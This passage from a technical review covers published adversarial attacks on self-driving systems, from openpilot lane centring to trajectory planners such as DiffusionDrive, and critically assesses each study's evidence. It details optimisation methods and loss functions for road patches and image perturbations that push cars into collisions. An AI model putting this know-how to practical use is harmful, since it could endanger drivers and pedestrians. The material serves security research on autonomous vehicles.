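Sato and colleagues designed the Dirty Road Patch, an attack that avoids both of Tesla's objections. It works on roads with lane lines, and it is meant to push the car out of its lane before an attentive driver can take over. The patch looks like a dirty road repair to a driver.

The required sideways movement follows from the width of the lane, L, and the width of the car, C. A centred car has a gap of (L − C)/2 on each side. Sato and colleagues use the width of a Toyota RAV4 including its mirrors, which their figures put at 2.13 metres, and US lane widths of 3.6 metres on a highway and 2.7 metres on a local road:

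highway: (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 metres

local road: (2.7 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.285 metres

The car's width includes its mirrors, so the car counts as having left its lane when a mirror reaches the line, even though its tyres are still inside. On a local road, that happens after the car moves less than 30 centimetres sideways.

The time limit of 2.5 seconds comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance uses 3 seconds, and the team chose the shortest figure to avoid overstating how well the attack works. These figures are for braking, but the team argues that they also apply to steering when the car has been steering itself, because the driver's hands are then passive, as the foot is before braking. They also cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that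 came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working. Still, 2.5 seconds is an average, and a driver who is already holding the wheel may correct the car sooner.

### Why one second of bad steering is enough

As described earlier, the cap on steering changes means that one fooled frame moves the car by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The effect of successive frames grows much faster than their number. The kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, shows why. In a short time Δt, the car's heading changes by

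v · Δt · tan(δ) / W

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and W the distance between the axles. If the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, δ grows in proportion to time, the heading grows with the square of time, and the sideways distance grows with the cube:

sideways distance ≈ v² · r · t³ / (6W)

Here r is the rate at which the front wheels' steering angle changes, in radians per second. The cap is 25 degrees per second at the steering wheel. With a steering ratio of 15 and 2.7 metres between the axles, a car at 45 mph moves about 9 centimetres sideways in the first half second and about 73 centimetres in the first full second, so twenty consecutive bad frames can take it out of a highway lane.

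The team's preliminary results fit this estimate. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, tested three highway scenarios with a slightly larger target of 0.745 metres. The car reached it in 1.3 seconds at 45 mph, 1.0 second at 65 mph and 0.9 seconds at 78 mph. Steering at the maximum rate from the start would take roughly 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 seconds, so the patches must have kept the steering near its limit for most of each attack.

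### How the patch takes account of the car's own movement

The patch has to keep working as it steers the car into new positions, and a recording of a normal drive contains no images from those positions. Driving a real car past every version of the patch would be impractical because the optimisation takes thousands of steps. A simulator would need a detailed 3D copy of the road and would slow down each step.

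Sato and colleagues instead compute the missing images from one ordinary recording of the road. For each frame, the procedure is:

1. Convert the recorded image into a view from above and paste the current draft of the patch at its fixed place on the road.
2. Shift and rotate this view to match the position and heading that the attacked car would have by now.
3. Convert it back into a camera image, crop it, and run openpilot on it to get a steering command.
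4. Feed the command into the bicycle model to find where the car will be in the next frame.

This distorts the image and leaves gaps at its edges, but openpilot's lane detector uses only a cropped area near the centre, which remains complete even after a shift of 1 metre and a rotation of 10 degrees.

The loss avoids the control software, which would block the gradient, by bending the path that this software follows. Let ρ_t(d) be the sideways position of the path at distance d ahead of the car in frame t, and ρ′_t(d) its slope, with slopes to the left counted as positive. To push the car left, the attacker in effect minimises

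λ · (strength of the dirt pattern) − Σ ρ′_t(d)

with the sum running over all frames and distances. The constant λ sets how much a faint pattern matters compared with a sharp bend. For an attack to the right, the slopes change sign.

The slope of the path must be differentiable with respect to the pixels. openpilot's network outputs points along each lane line, and the software fits a polynomial curve to them. Sato and colleagues write this fit as a single least-squares formula, then average the coefficients of the left and right curves to get the path. Both steps are differentiable.

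Each frame yields its own gradient for the patch, and these gradients often conflict. The team projects them onto a view from above and averages them, giving more weight to frames in which the patch covers more pixels. Without this weighting, the early frames, in which the whole patch is visible but small and far away, would dominate. The procedure then changes the patch slightly, recomputes the whole drive, and repeats these steps until the car's predicted position has moved far enough sideways. The team also adds random errors to the car's position and some blur during the optimisation, so that the patch does not depend on one exact course or a perfectly sharp image.

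The pattern has to look like dirt. The patch starts out the colour of asphalt, and the optimiser may only brighten it in shades of grey, keeping it darker than the lane lines. In the main tests, the optimiser may alter at most half of the patch's area. Where the patch covers a real lane line, the team redraws the line in the same place so that human drivers still have correct markings to follow.

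### Tests on recorded drives

The main test targeted openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. It used 40 ten-second clips from comma2k19, a collection of drives between San Jose and San Francisco recorded by openpilot's own dashcam. Half the clips show highways and half local roads, and none has a car close ahead. For each clip the team computed one patch to push the car left and one to push it right, making 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long.

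The team repeated the test with three values of λ, which controls how faint the patch is. An attack succeeded if it moved the car sideways by 0.735 or 0.285 metres, depending on the scenario, within 2.5 seconds. The faintest patches succeeded in 78 of 80 scenarios (97.5%), and the two stronger versions succeeded in all 80. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

Sato and colleagues tested these patches in simulation, using the same motion model to help compute the patches and to predict the car's path. An error in the model could therefore make a patch look more effective than it is. To check this, they disturbed the car's position at every control step. With the largest disturbances, the car was on average about a metre from the course assumed when computing the patch, and 95% of attacks still succeeded. Starting the car near the edge of the lane lowered the success rate to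 88% at worst.

They also compared the patch with two simpler attacks. One was a patch optimised for many random views of a single frame with the expectation method described earlier. The other was a straight white line 10 centimetres wide, and they tried every combination of start and end points at 20-centimetre intervals. The table gives the success rate of the attacks for different lengths of the altered area.

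| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Road Patch | 66.25 | 82.50 | 90.75 | 100 |
| Patch optimised for a single frame | 0 | 8.75 | 21.25 | 50.00 |
| White line | 2.50 | 13.75 | 31.25 | 53.75 |

(One figure must contain a small error, since 90.75% of 80 scenarios is not a whole number.)

Sato and colleagues attribute their patch's advantage over the single-frame patch to their prediction of the car's movement. They are probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the single-frame patch ignores the car's response and is also optimised for only one frame of the drive. Testing a patch optimised over all the recorded frames, but without the motion model, would have separated the two effects.

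A white line 12 metres long, more than twice the length of the Tesla sticker pattern, almost never pulled openpilot out of a properly marked lane. A short false marking therefore seems to work only on roads without real lines, at least with this system. A plain white line 36 metres long, however, worked in more than half the scenarios, without any gradient-based optimisation.

The attack could succeed with the patch covering only part of the 36 metres. When the team divided the area into 15 sections and kept only the 8 with the strongest pattern, 93.8% of attacks still succeeded, and with 6 sections 76.3% did. None of five simple image filters tested as defences stopped the patch without also disturbing normal driving.

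To test whether drivers would notice the attack in time, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk images of a local road from the driver's seat and asked whether they would take over from the lane-centring system. With the two fainter patches, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about as many as with a clean patch. Even with the strongest pattern and only one second left, the share stayed below 25%. The result suggests that people don't regard a dirty patch as a danger. However, the participants were judging still images, and the team had excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the unaltered road. The survey also didn't measure how drivers react when the steering wheel starts to turn.

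### Other versions of openpilot

Tesla and General Motors don't publish their lane detectors, so the team used older versions of openpilot to test whether the attack depends on one network. Version 0.5.9 has 1.6 million weights and a simple form of memory between frames. Versions 0.6.6 and 0.7.0 have roughly 4 million each and a more elaborate memory. Patches computed separately for each version succeeded 100% of the time on 0.5.9 and 0.7.0 and 90% of the time on 0.6.6. Patches computed for one version and used against another succeeded 63% of the time on average.

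That 63% matters because an attacker might not need the exact version running in the car. But all three networks come from one developer and do the same job, so they provide little evidence about transfer to a Tesla or a Cadillac. Sato and colleagues say they don't know whether the attack would work on those cars.

The success rates from 2019's networks also don't carry over to openpilot as it is now. The version that Gao and colleagues started from in 2026 has about a hundred times as many weights as 0.7.0. It still outputs a path that an attacker could try to bend, but only a new test could show whether a patch can keep that path bent for a full second.

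### A printed patch at 1:12 scale

Printers and cameras both change a pattern's colours. To test this, Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch on paper at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's dashcam at them from a tripod. Before printing, they measured how the printer and camera altered each shade of grey and adjusted the pattern to compensate.

Without the patch, openpilot commanded 0.9 degrees of steering to the right. The team had designed the patch to produce a command of 23.4 degrees to the left, and in the camera test it produced 24.5 degrees. When they varied the light from 15 to 1,210 lux, roughly from a dim sunrise to midday under cloud, the command stayed between 20 and 25 degrees. They also moved the camera to 45 positions, at different distances and offsets from the lane centre, and got commands between 23 and 26 degrees.

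The printed-patch test is good evidence that the pattern still works when it is printed and seen through a camera from a different viewpoint. The test covered one patch, with a stationary camera and no direct sunlight, which can be a hundred times brighter than the brightest setting used. It measured steering commands, not whether a car would leave its lane. Under the steering cap, a car needs almost a second to turn its steering wheel by 23.4 degrees, so the command has to persist while the car moves. The printed patch represented a 12-metre patch, and patches of that length succeeded in only 66% of scenarios on the recorded drives.

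### Collisions in a simulator

In the simulator LGSVL, openpilot's steering moved a simulated car and a graphics engine drew each new view, so the test no longer relied on reshaped recordings. The team ran openpilot 0.6.6 on a highway at 65 mph, with a concrete barrier to the left of the lane, and on a local road at 45 mph, with a truck approaching in the opposite lane.

The car hit the barrier or the truck in every attacked run, from 18 starting positions. The paper's text describes ten runs from each position, or 180 per scene, but its results table lists 100. Both give a success rate of 100%. The attacks took 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without a patch, the car strayed no more than about 2 centimetres on average.

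When the car started off-centre, openpilot first steered it back towards the middle of the lane, and then the patch pulled it to the left. The attack could therefore overcome openpilot's steering corrections, something the recorded drives could show only approximately. But the patch was 70 metres long, nearly twice as long as the longest one in the recorded tests. The tests also covered only two scenes, so they provide little evidence of how well the attack would work on bends, in rain or in traffic.

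### The Camry trials

The simulator lacked a real car's other safety systems, so the researchers installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it along a quiet dead-end road at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane to represent a barrier or an oncoming vehicle.

The researchers ran this road test without a patch by changing openpilot's code so that, at a chosen moment, a stored sequence of false lane lines replaced the lane detector's output. The sequence came from a simulated attack at the same speed. The camera and the network did not contribute to the error, but the control software, the steering and the car's safety systems worked as usual.

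In all ten attacked trials the car hit the boxes, five times with its front and five times with its side. In ten trials without the attack, it never touched them. The car's warning and assistance systems behaved as follows:

- The lane departure warning never sounded. It relies on the same lane detector as the steering, so it used the same false lines.
- Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed to a car in front, did nothing because there was no car in front.
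- The forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before the impact. At 28 mph, that is about 6 metres away.
- Automatic emergency braking never came on. After checking the manual, the researchers suggested that Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely.

The silence of the lane departure warning is the most general of these findings, because a warning that shares its input with the steering can't detect an error in that input, whatever caused it. The braking result is weaker. Cardboard boxes reflect radar poorly and don't look like a car or a pedestrian, so the system might have reacted differently to a real obstacle. A forward-looking system also has little time to react when the car drifts sideways towards something beside its lane.

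The trials also differed from a real attack because a stored sequence doesn't change when the car moves, so openpilot had no chance to detect the true lane again and recover. The trials show that once the lane detector is wrong for about a second, nothing else in this car prevents the collision. They don't show whether a patch on asphalt can keep the detector wrong for that long. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the complete attack with a real vehicle, because they had no access to a private test track and openpilot's minimum speed made the experiment dangerous.

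### Four lane detectors compared

openpilot finds lanes by fitting curves, but other detectors work differently. In 2021, Sato and Chen took one published network of each main type and attacked all four. SCNN decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a lane line. UltraFast picks at most one point per line in each row of the image. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve. LaneATT starts from a set of straight candidate lines and predicts how far the real line departs from each.

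Researchers usually rank such networks by accuracy, the share of sampled points that lie within 20 pixels of the true line. Sato and Chen also connected each network to openpilot's steering software and predicted the car's path with the same motion model as before. They attacked each of 20 recorded highway drives twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. An attack succeeded if the car moved 0.735 metres in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds.

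They tried three attacks. The first was the Dirty Road Patch, made with full access to the network. The second was the same kind of patch made without access, where the attacker estimates the gradient by trying many small random changes and comparing the outputs. The third was a white line, also made without access, with a search program choosing its ends and width. All figures in the table are percentages.

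| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, white line | Success, white-box patch | Success, black-box patch | Success, white line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94 | 78 | 78 | 53 | 90 |
| SCNN | 89 | 72 | 78 | 43 | 58 |
| UltraFast | 87 | 58 | 75 | 50 | 83 |
| PolyLaneNet | 72 | 68 | 48 | 25 | 30 |

LaneATT had the highest accuracy with and without the white line, yet the line caused its car to leave the lane in 90% of attempts. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy on normal images and was the hardest to attack. Sato and Chen call the rankings by accuracy and by resistance to attack opposite, which is an overstatement because UltraFast ranked poorly on both. Still, accuracy was a poor guide to which network would keep the car in its lane.

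Accuracy can misjudge how the car will steer because it measures only how many predicted points fall within 20 pixels of the real lines. If a network places both lines 25 pixels too far to the left but parallel to the real ones, every point counts as wrong, though the car still drives nearly straight. If the network bends the lines slightly, most points may stay within 20 pixels while the path curves out of the lane. Accuracy also weights distant and near points equally, although near points matter more for steering. In one example, SCNN scored 79% with heavily curved lines, while PolyLaneNet scored 76% with lines almost parallel to the real ones.

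The simple white line worked better than the black-box patch on all four networks. Sato and Chen suspect that requiring the patch to look like dirt makes the problem too complicated to solve with estimated gradients. An attacker without access to the network might therefore do better with a pattern defined by only a few numbers, like the black lines Boloor and colleagues had used in CARLA.

PolyLaneNet's good result may not hold on bends. The network favours straight lines because most of its training images show straight roads, and the test used highways, which are also mostly straight. The tests also used a different camera and different roads from those in all four networks' training images. Even without an attack, the simulated car strayed at least 0.735 metres from the human driver's course in 20 to 30% of cases with the other three networks, against 5% with PolyLaneNet. Some of the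 apparent weakness under attack may therefore come from the unfamiliar images. The benchmark *LanEvil* (2024) tests lane detectors against misleading conditions in the environment, such as lighting effects, instead of computed patterns.

The transfer results raise a further doubt about PolyLaneNet. White lines computed against PolyLaneNet itself caused a departure to either side in 48% of attempts, but lines computed against LaneATT did so on PolyLaneNet in 90%. The search on PolyLaneNet had therefore missed effective lines.

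## Attacks on networks that plan a trajectory, 2023–2026

The attacks on lane centring aimed only to shift the car's path sideways. A network that plans a trajectory through city traffic also determines when the car stops, how fast it goes and which side of an obstacle it passes, so an attacker has more ways to make the plan dangerous. *Adversarial Driving* (2023), an early white-box attack, still only pushed a car out of its lane. Sahu and colleagues point out that its target was a simple camera-only network, which the attack's developers had built themselves and which drove in simulators without traffic. Later studies attacked published planners such as UniAD, TransFuser and DiffusionDrive.

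### How an error grows inside a planner

UniAD's tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning modules work in a chain, so an error in an early module becomes part of the input to the later ones. Suppose each module's output changes by three times the change in its input. After three modules, an error of 0.01 has grown to

0.01 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 0.27

If each module instead halved the error, only about 0.001 would remain. The final error depends on how sensitive the modules are, and training a planner to drive accurately on ordinary images does not directly limit that sensitivity.

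Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, exploited this build-up. They added noise to the camera image and to the input of every module. If one module outputs Q, the next receives Q + N, where N is a computed noise pattern of limited size. In the example above, noise of 0.01 at the input of each of the three modules gives an error of 0.03 after the first, 3 × (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.12 after the second and 0.39 after the third.

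The attack needs full access to the network and was tested open-loop on recorded data. To use it on a road, an attacker would have to write into the driving computer's memory while the car was moving, and with that access they could replace the planned path directly. The method is more useful to developers studying how a planner responds to errors between its modules.

UniAda (2024), another white-box attack, disturbs steering and speed together. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe it as an optimisation with several objectives and adaptive weights. The weights matter because steering and speed have different units and gradients. If the attack simply added the two errors, it might use all of its allowed pixel changes on whichever output is easier to alter. Disturbing both can also do more harm than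 disturbing either alone. For example, a car pointing slightly off course drifts out of its lane twice as fast if the attack also doubles its speed.

### Altering an image through a generative model

Most digital attacks add noise directly to the pixels, which can leave a visible grain. Adversarial Flow Matching, the attack that Zeng and colleagues propose, makes its changes inside a generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images. One part of the model compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can rebuild the image from it. Another part has learned the average velocity that carries random noise to a realistic latent, so that a single step is enough:

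latent = noise − average velocity

The attack compresses the camera image into a latent, runs the model's single step backwards to find the matching noise, and adds a small change to the noise and another to the velocity. It then runs the step forwards and rebuilds the image. It compares the target network's responses to the new and original images, adjusts both changes, and repeats the process 50 times. Because there is only one step, changing the velocity amounts to changing the finished latent directly.

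Zeng and colleagues maximise the change in the features that the target's transformer backbone, its main image-processing part, extracts from the image, rather than targeting the planned path. Features from the lower 45% of the image, which usually shows the road, count three times as much as the rest. A second term gives extra weight to the parts the transformer relies on most. A third keeps the spread of the latent's values close to the original, so that the result still looks like a photograph.

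The paper calls the attack grey-box because it does not need the planning part of the target. However, the attack needs gradients from the target's backbone, and computing them requires the backbone's weights. The paper also claims that an attacker only has to know that the target contains a transformer, which would be true only if images computed on one model also worked on another.

The direct tests used TransFuser and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. An attack succeeded if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed from the lane by more than a set distance. The table compares the method with projected gradient descent on the pixels. Shift is the average distance between the points planned with the attack and the corresponding points planned without it.

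| Model and scenes | Flow matching: shift (m) | Flow matching: success (%) | Pixel noise: shift (m) | Pixel noise: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, busy junctions | 3.7 | 69 | 5.8 | 85 |
| TransFuser, highways | 4.9 | 88 | 6.0 | 92 |
| SimLingo, day | 3.4 | 87 | 6.8 | 95 |
| SimLingo, night | 3.0 | 86 | 6.2 | 97 |

Ordinary pixel noise was stronger than flow matching every time, but flow matching's changes are harder to see. On a scale of perceived difference where 0 means identical, the daytime SimLingo images scored 0.07 with flow matching and 0.35 with pixel noise. This difference matters if a person or a filter inspects the images, but nobody normally watches the camera feed of a moving car.

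The transfer tests don't support the claim that knowing about the transformer is enough. Images computed on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser only 12.8% of the time. Images computed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time, but all six attack methods in the comparison scored between 45% and 51% in that direction. One of them, which only shifts colours, succeeded against SimLingo in 25 to 32% of cases when computed on SimLingo itself, but in 45% when computed on TransFuser. An attack should not normally work better when it is computed on a different model from the one it targets. SimLingo may have planned badly on many of those images for some other reason, such as unfamiliar scenes, and a test with random noise would have helped to check this.

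Zeng and colleagues also ran SimLingo closed-loop in CARLA on ten routes, with one attack every ten frames. Without an attack, it completed every route. Under the flow-matching attack, it completed 17% of the distance on average, with 1.5 collisions per route and an off-road rate of 40%, the highest of any method. Pixel noise caused more collisions (2.4 per route) but an off-road rate of only 16%. The colour-shifting method left the car standing still on all ten routes. Route completion alone is a poor measure of harm, because here it was zero without any dangerous driving.

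Flow matching also left the car blocked on six of the ten routes, so the paper's distinction between attacks that freeze the car and attacks that misdirect it is a matter of degree. It is also odd that colour shifts stopped the car completely if nine out of ten images were clean. Either SimLingo stays stopped after an occasional altered image, or each altered image remained in effect until the next one.

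Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to compute, which is too slow to attack a live 30-frame-per-second video feed. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing the patterns on billboards instead, but they did not test this, and a pattern designed to cover a whole image may not work when confined to a billboard.

### Blurred, striped and haunted camera images

Sahu and colleagues tested cruder disturbances that require no access to the driving model. They added blur, coloured strips or ghost objects to the input images of TransFuser and InterFuser, two similar planners that combine cameras with lidar. InterFuser also has a safety controller that limits the steering, throttle and brake commands. The ghost objects come from an attack on object detectors that adds faint traces of many objects to the picture, changing each pixel by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255.

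Both models drove the same 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA, receiving 20 images per second. The researchers disturbed every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image (about twice a second). Without disturbance, TransFuser had a driving score of 100 and InterFuser 74.2. The table shows the scores under attack.

| Disturbance | TransFuser, every image | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser, every image | Every 4th | Every 11th |
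|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Strips, low strength | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Strips, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Strips, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Sahu and colleagues report that driving scores fell by up to 99%. The lowest score, 0.1, came from continuous blur on TransFuser. The car collided 11 times and ran 3 red lights before getting stuck 65% of the way along the route. Strong strips in every image produced almost the same score, but the car moved about 3 metres, broke no rules and stayed blocked.

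Blur was the only disturbance that consistently lowered both models' scores as it became more frequent. When it affected every image, InterFuser's average distance from the lane centre rose from 0.14 to 5.13 metres. When it affected every fourth image, both models stayed as close to the lane centre as usual, but TransFuser collided three times, and InterFuser collided once and ran a red light. Occasional blur therefore seems to affect how the models respond to traffic more than how they follow the road.

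The other rows show no clear trend. Strong strips in every fourth image left TransFuser with a perfect score, while the same strips in every eleventh image led to three collisions. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip covers something important, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. A single collision with another vehicle lowers the score on a completed route from 100 to 60, and a second lowers it to 36, so many of the differences in the table come from one or two events on one route.

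InterFuser's results show how large this random variation can be. Without an attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time with a quarter of the route left. It finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs, three of them with a perfect score. The attacks are unlikely to have improved its driving. Only the largest effects, such as those of continuous blur, are clearly larger than this variation, and measuring the rest would take many more runs and routes. InterFuser generally did better than TransFuser under attack, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller, but the two models also differ in other ways.

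Researchers have produced blur and strips on real cameras. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser, which then corrected for nonexistent shaking and blurred the picture. In *GlitchHiker* (2023), Jiang, Ji and colleagues used electromagnetic signals to corrupt image data on its way from the sensor to the processor. Pulsed light, which Sahu and colleagues did not test, can have a similar effect. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a light that flickers during this process brightens only some rows. Köhler and colleagues demonstrated this with a laser on real cameras in 2021. The ghost objects, by contrast, are exact pixel changes that software makes after the camera has captured the image.

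These camera experiments examined tasks such as object detection, not complete planners like TransFuser. The CARLA tests also disturbed all three of the car's cameras. On a road, an attacker would have to disturb several cameras on a moving vehicle at once, for long enough to affect its driving.

### Choosing from a fixed list of trajectories

DERAIL, an attack that Bouzidi and colleagues published in June 2026, targets planners that choose from a fixed list of candidate trajectories. A scoring head, a small network that reads the planner's bird's-eye-view feature map, scores each candidate, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The attacker cannot add a dangerous trajectory to the list but doesn't need to, because the list has to include sharp turns, hard braking and fast straight runs, which are necessary in some situations and dangerous in others.

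The four planners in the study score trajectories differently. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical trajectories, refines them in two steps and scores them with a single head. The other three belong to the GTRS family. GTRS-DP has 4,096 candidates and one head that scores how closely each resembles human driving. GTRS-Aug has 8,192 and GTRS-Dense has 16,384, and both add heads that predict collisions, road departures and other safety problems. These safety heads are also learned networks that read the same feature map, so an attack that corrupts the map can corrupt their predictions too.

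Suppose a car is standing 15 metres ahead and the planner is choosing between two trajectories. Trajectory A stops after 10 metres and scores 2.00. Trajectory B continues for 30 metres and scores 1.90, so the planner picks A. A faint change in the image then lowers A's score to 1.94 and raises B's to 1.96. Each score has moved by only 0.06, but the planner now picks B, which runs through the standing car.

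This jump makes the planner fragile, but it also hides the weakness from an attacker who uses gradients. Until the ranking flips, the output stays at exactly 10 metres, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction for the search. This is why Bouzidi and colleagues calculate it on a weighted average of all the candidates. The weights come from the softmax function:

weight of candidate v = exp(β · score of v) / sum of exp(β · score) over all candidates

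With β = 1, A has a weight of 0.525 and B has 0.475, so the average distance is 0.525 × 10 + 0.475 × 30 = 19.5 metres. After the change in the image, the average is 20.1 metres. The car never drives the average, because no trajectory on the list has that length. But the average rises smoothly as B's weight increases, so the attacker can use it to find which pixel changes help.

A large β brings the average close to the planner's real choice but flattens the gradient. In this example, a change in B's score moves the average about 1/55 as much with β = 100 as with β = 1.

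The evidence for DERAIL comes from its experiments, because the mathematical argument Bouzidi and colleagues give for the attack proves less than they claim. If option A outscores option B by m, and a disturbance can move each score by at most s, the order can change only if 2s is at least m. This proves that a smaller disturbance cannot flip the choice. They state it as a guarantee that any large enough disturbance of the feature map will flip the choice, but a large one might move both scores in the same direction and leave the order unchanged. A similar bound for DiffusionDrive's refinement steps limits how far an error can grow but sets no minimum.

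### Three ways to make a plan dangerous

DERAIL's loss has three parts. Let x_t be how far ahead the planned point at time t lies, y_t how far it lies to the side, and D_t the distance from that point to the next. The attack maximises a weighted sum of

forward aggression = average of x_t − γ · sum of |y_t|

boundary push = average of |y_t| + μ · largest |y_t|

sudden braking = −average of D_t + λ · sum of (D_t − D_(t−1))²

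The first part rewards driving far and straight, the second rewards moving sideways, and the third rewards short or uneven progress. The constants γ, μ and λ set the balance within each part. The attacker doesn't need the correct trajectory or the positions of other vehicles, because none of the three parts uses them and a fast, straight plan tends to hit whatever is in front.

The parts of the attack conflict to some extent, since a car can't drive as far as possible and brake hard at the same time. Bouzidi and colleagues removed one part at a time in a smaller test, apparently of 79 scenes, judging by the percentages. Without forward aggression, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 63% to 41% and GTRS-Dense's from 49% to 18%. Without the boundary push, DiffusionDrive left the road in 4% of scenes instead of 41%. Removing sudden braking, however, increased collisions for three of the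 four planners.

### Changes to every pixel of the front camera

The main tests used recorded city drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. The digital attack changed only the front camera's image, by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, and computed a new pattern for each scene. The table gives results without and with the attack. Collisions and road departures are percentages of scenes, and the PDM score ranges from 0 to 1.

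| Planner | Collisions | Road departures | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 → 38.4 | 2.0 → 32.0 | 0.91 → 0.37 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 → 50.7 | 3.5 → 60.4 | 0.78 → 0.16 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 → 45.0 | 0.4 → 47.9 | 0.83 → 0.22 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 → 25.8 | 1.0 → 10.5 | 0.83 → 0.50 |

The paper's conclusion gives collision rates of up to 60.4%, but the highest collision rate in its results is 50.65%, for GTRS-DP. The 60.4% appears to be GTRS-DP's road-departure rate, which was 60.38%.

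The choice of loss made a large difference. On DiffusionDrive, an attack that increased the network's own training loss, with the same pixel budget and number of steps as DERAIL, caused collisions in 21% of scenes, about half DERAIL's rate. An attack that only tried to change the image encoder's features had almost no effect, with a collision rate of 1.0% and a PDM score of 0.92. Adversarial Flow Matching also targets features, but it shifted TransFuser's plans by several metres. The effect of a large change in the features therefore depends on how the rest of the planner responds to it.

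Bouzidi and colleagues also measured, on two drives, how closely the direction of each attack's gradient matched that of a separate loss built to cause collisions. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on the two drives, while the training-loss attack scored close to zero. This fits the explanation that DERAIL does more damage because it pushes the plan towards collisions.

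The results are weaker evidence that the fixed list itself is the problem, because the study includes no planner without one. If small leads make a planner easier to attack, longer lists should be more vulnerable, because more candidates lie close together. Yet GTRS-Dense has the longest list and lost the least. Its safety heads may have helped, though GTRS-Aug has the same kinds of heads and lost nearly twice as much. The attack may also have been poorly suited to GTRS-Dense. According to the paper's appendix, the softmax average for the GTRS planners uses only the imitation head's scores, so the gradient may have ignored the safety heads that also influence the final choice.

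Much smaller changes also worked against GTRS-Aug, causing collisions in 30% of scenes with a limit of 2 brightness levels and in 51% with a limit of 8. Raising the limit from 16 to 32 made no further difference. Attacking DiffusionDrive's left camera alone caused collisions in 41% of scenes, compared with 44% for the front camera in the same test. For GTRS-DP, the figures were 25% for the left camera and 54% for the front.

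Computing a new pattern for every image is too slow for a moving car, so the paper also tests a single pattern added to every frame. This pattern caused collisions in 35% of scenes for DiffusionDrive and 15% for GTRS-Dense, compared with 44% and 37% for patterns computed separately for each image. An attacker who already controlled the camera feed could prepare such a pattern in advance. The paper presents this as a sign that physical attacks are feasible, but the pattern still changes every pixel by an exact amount, which no object in the street can do.

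The attacker also needs to compute the pattern on the right model. Patterns computed on DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa. Within the GTRS family, a pattern computed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's PDM score from 0.86 to 0.78, a much smaller drop than a direct attack caused. The GTRS planners share the same type of image encoder and the same image size, whereas DiffusionDrive uses a different encoder and smaller images. Poor transfer between models is a real, though unintended, obstacle for attackers as long as manufacturers use different designs and keep their weights secret.

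### A simulated patch on the vehicle ahead

For their other attack, Bouzidi and colleagues pasted a patch onto the nearest vehicle in the image, 5 to 10 metres ahead. The patch was half as wide and half as high as the vehicle's outline. They left out scenes without a suitable vehicle. As a control, they pasted a patch of random colours in the same place. The table gives collision rates in percent.

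| Planner | No patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The random patch hides the same part of the vehicle but hardly changed the collision rates, so the increase for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug must come mainly from the computed pattern. For GTRS-DP, the planner that suffered most from the digital attack, the patch added little more than one percentage point to the collision rate.

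DiffusionDrive allows the fairest comparison between the two attacks, because its collision rate without an attack was about the same in both sets of scenes. The digital attack raised the rate from 1.0% to 38.4%, and the patch raised it from 1.3% to 13.6%. The patch would be expected to have a weaker effect, because it covers only a small part of the image and has to work for a whole drive, while the digital attack can change the entire front image and adapts to each scene.

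Even 13.6% may overstate how well the patch would work on a new street. The paper describes the patch as universal, but its appendix explains that the team computed a separate patch for each recorded drive and scored it on that same drive. A printed patch would have to work on roads, cars and lighting that weren't used to compute it.

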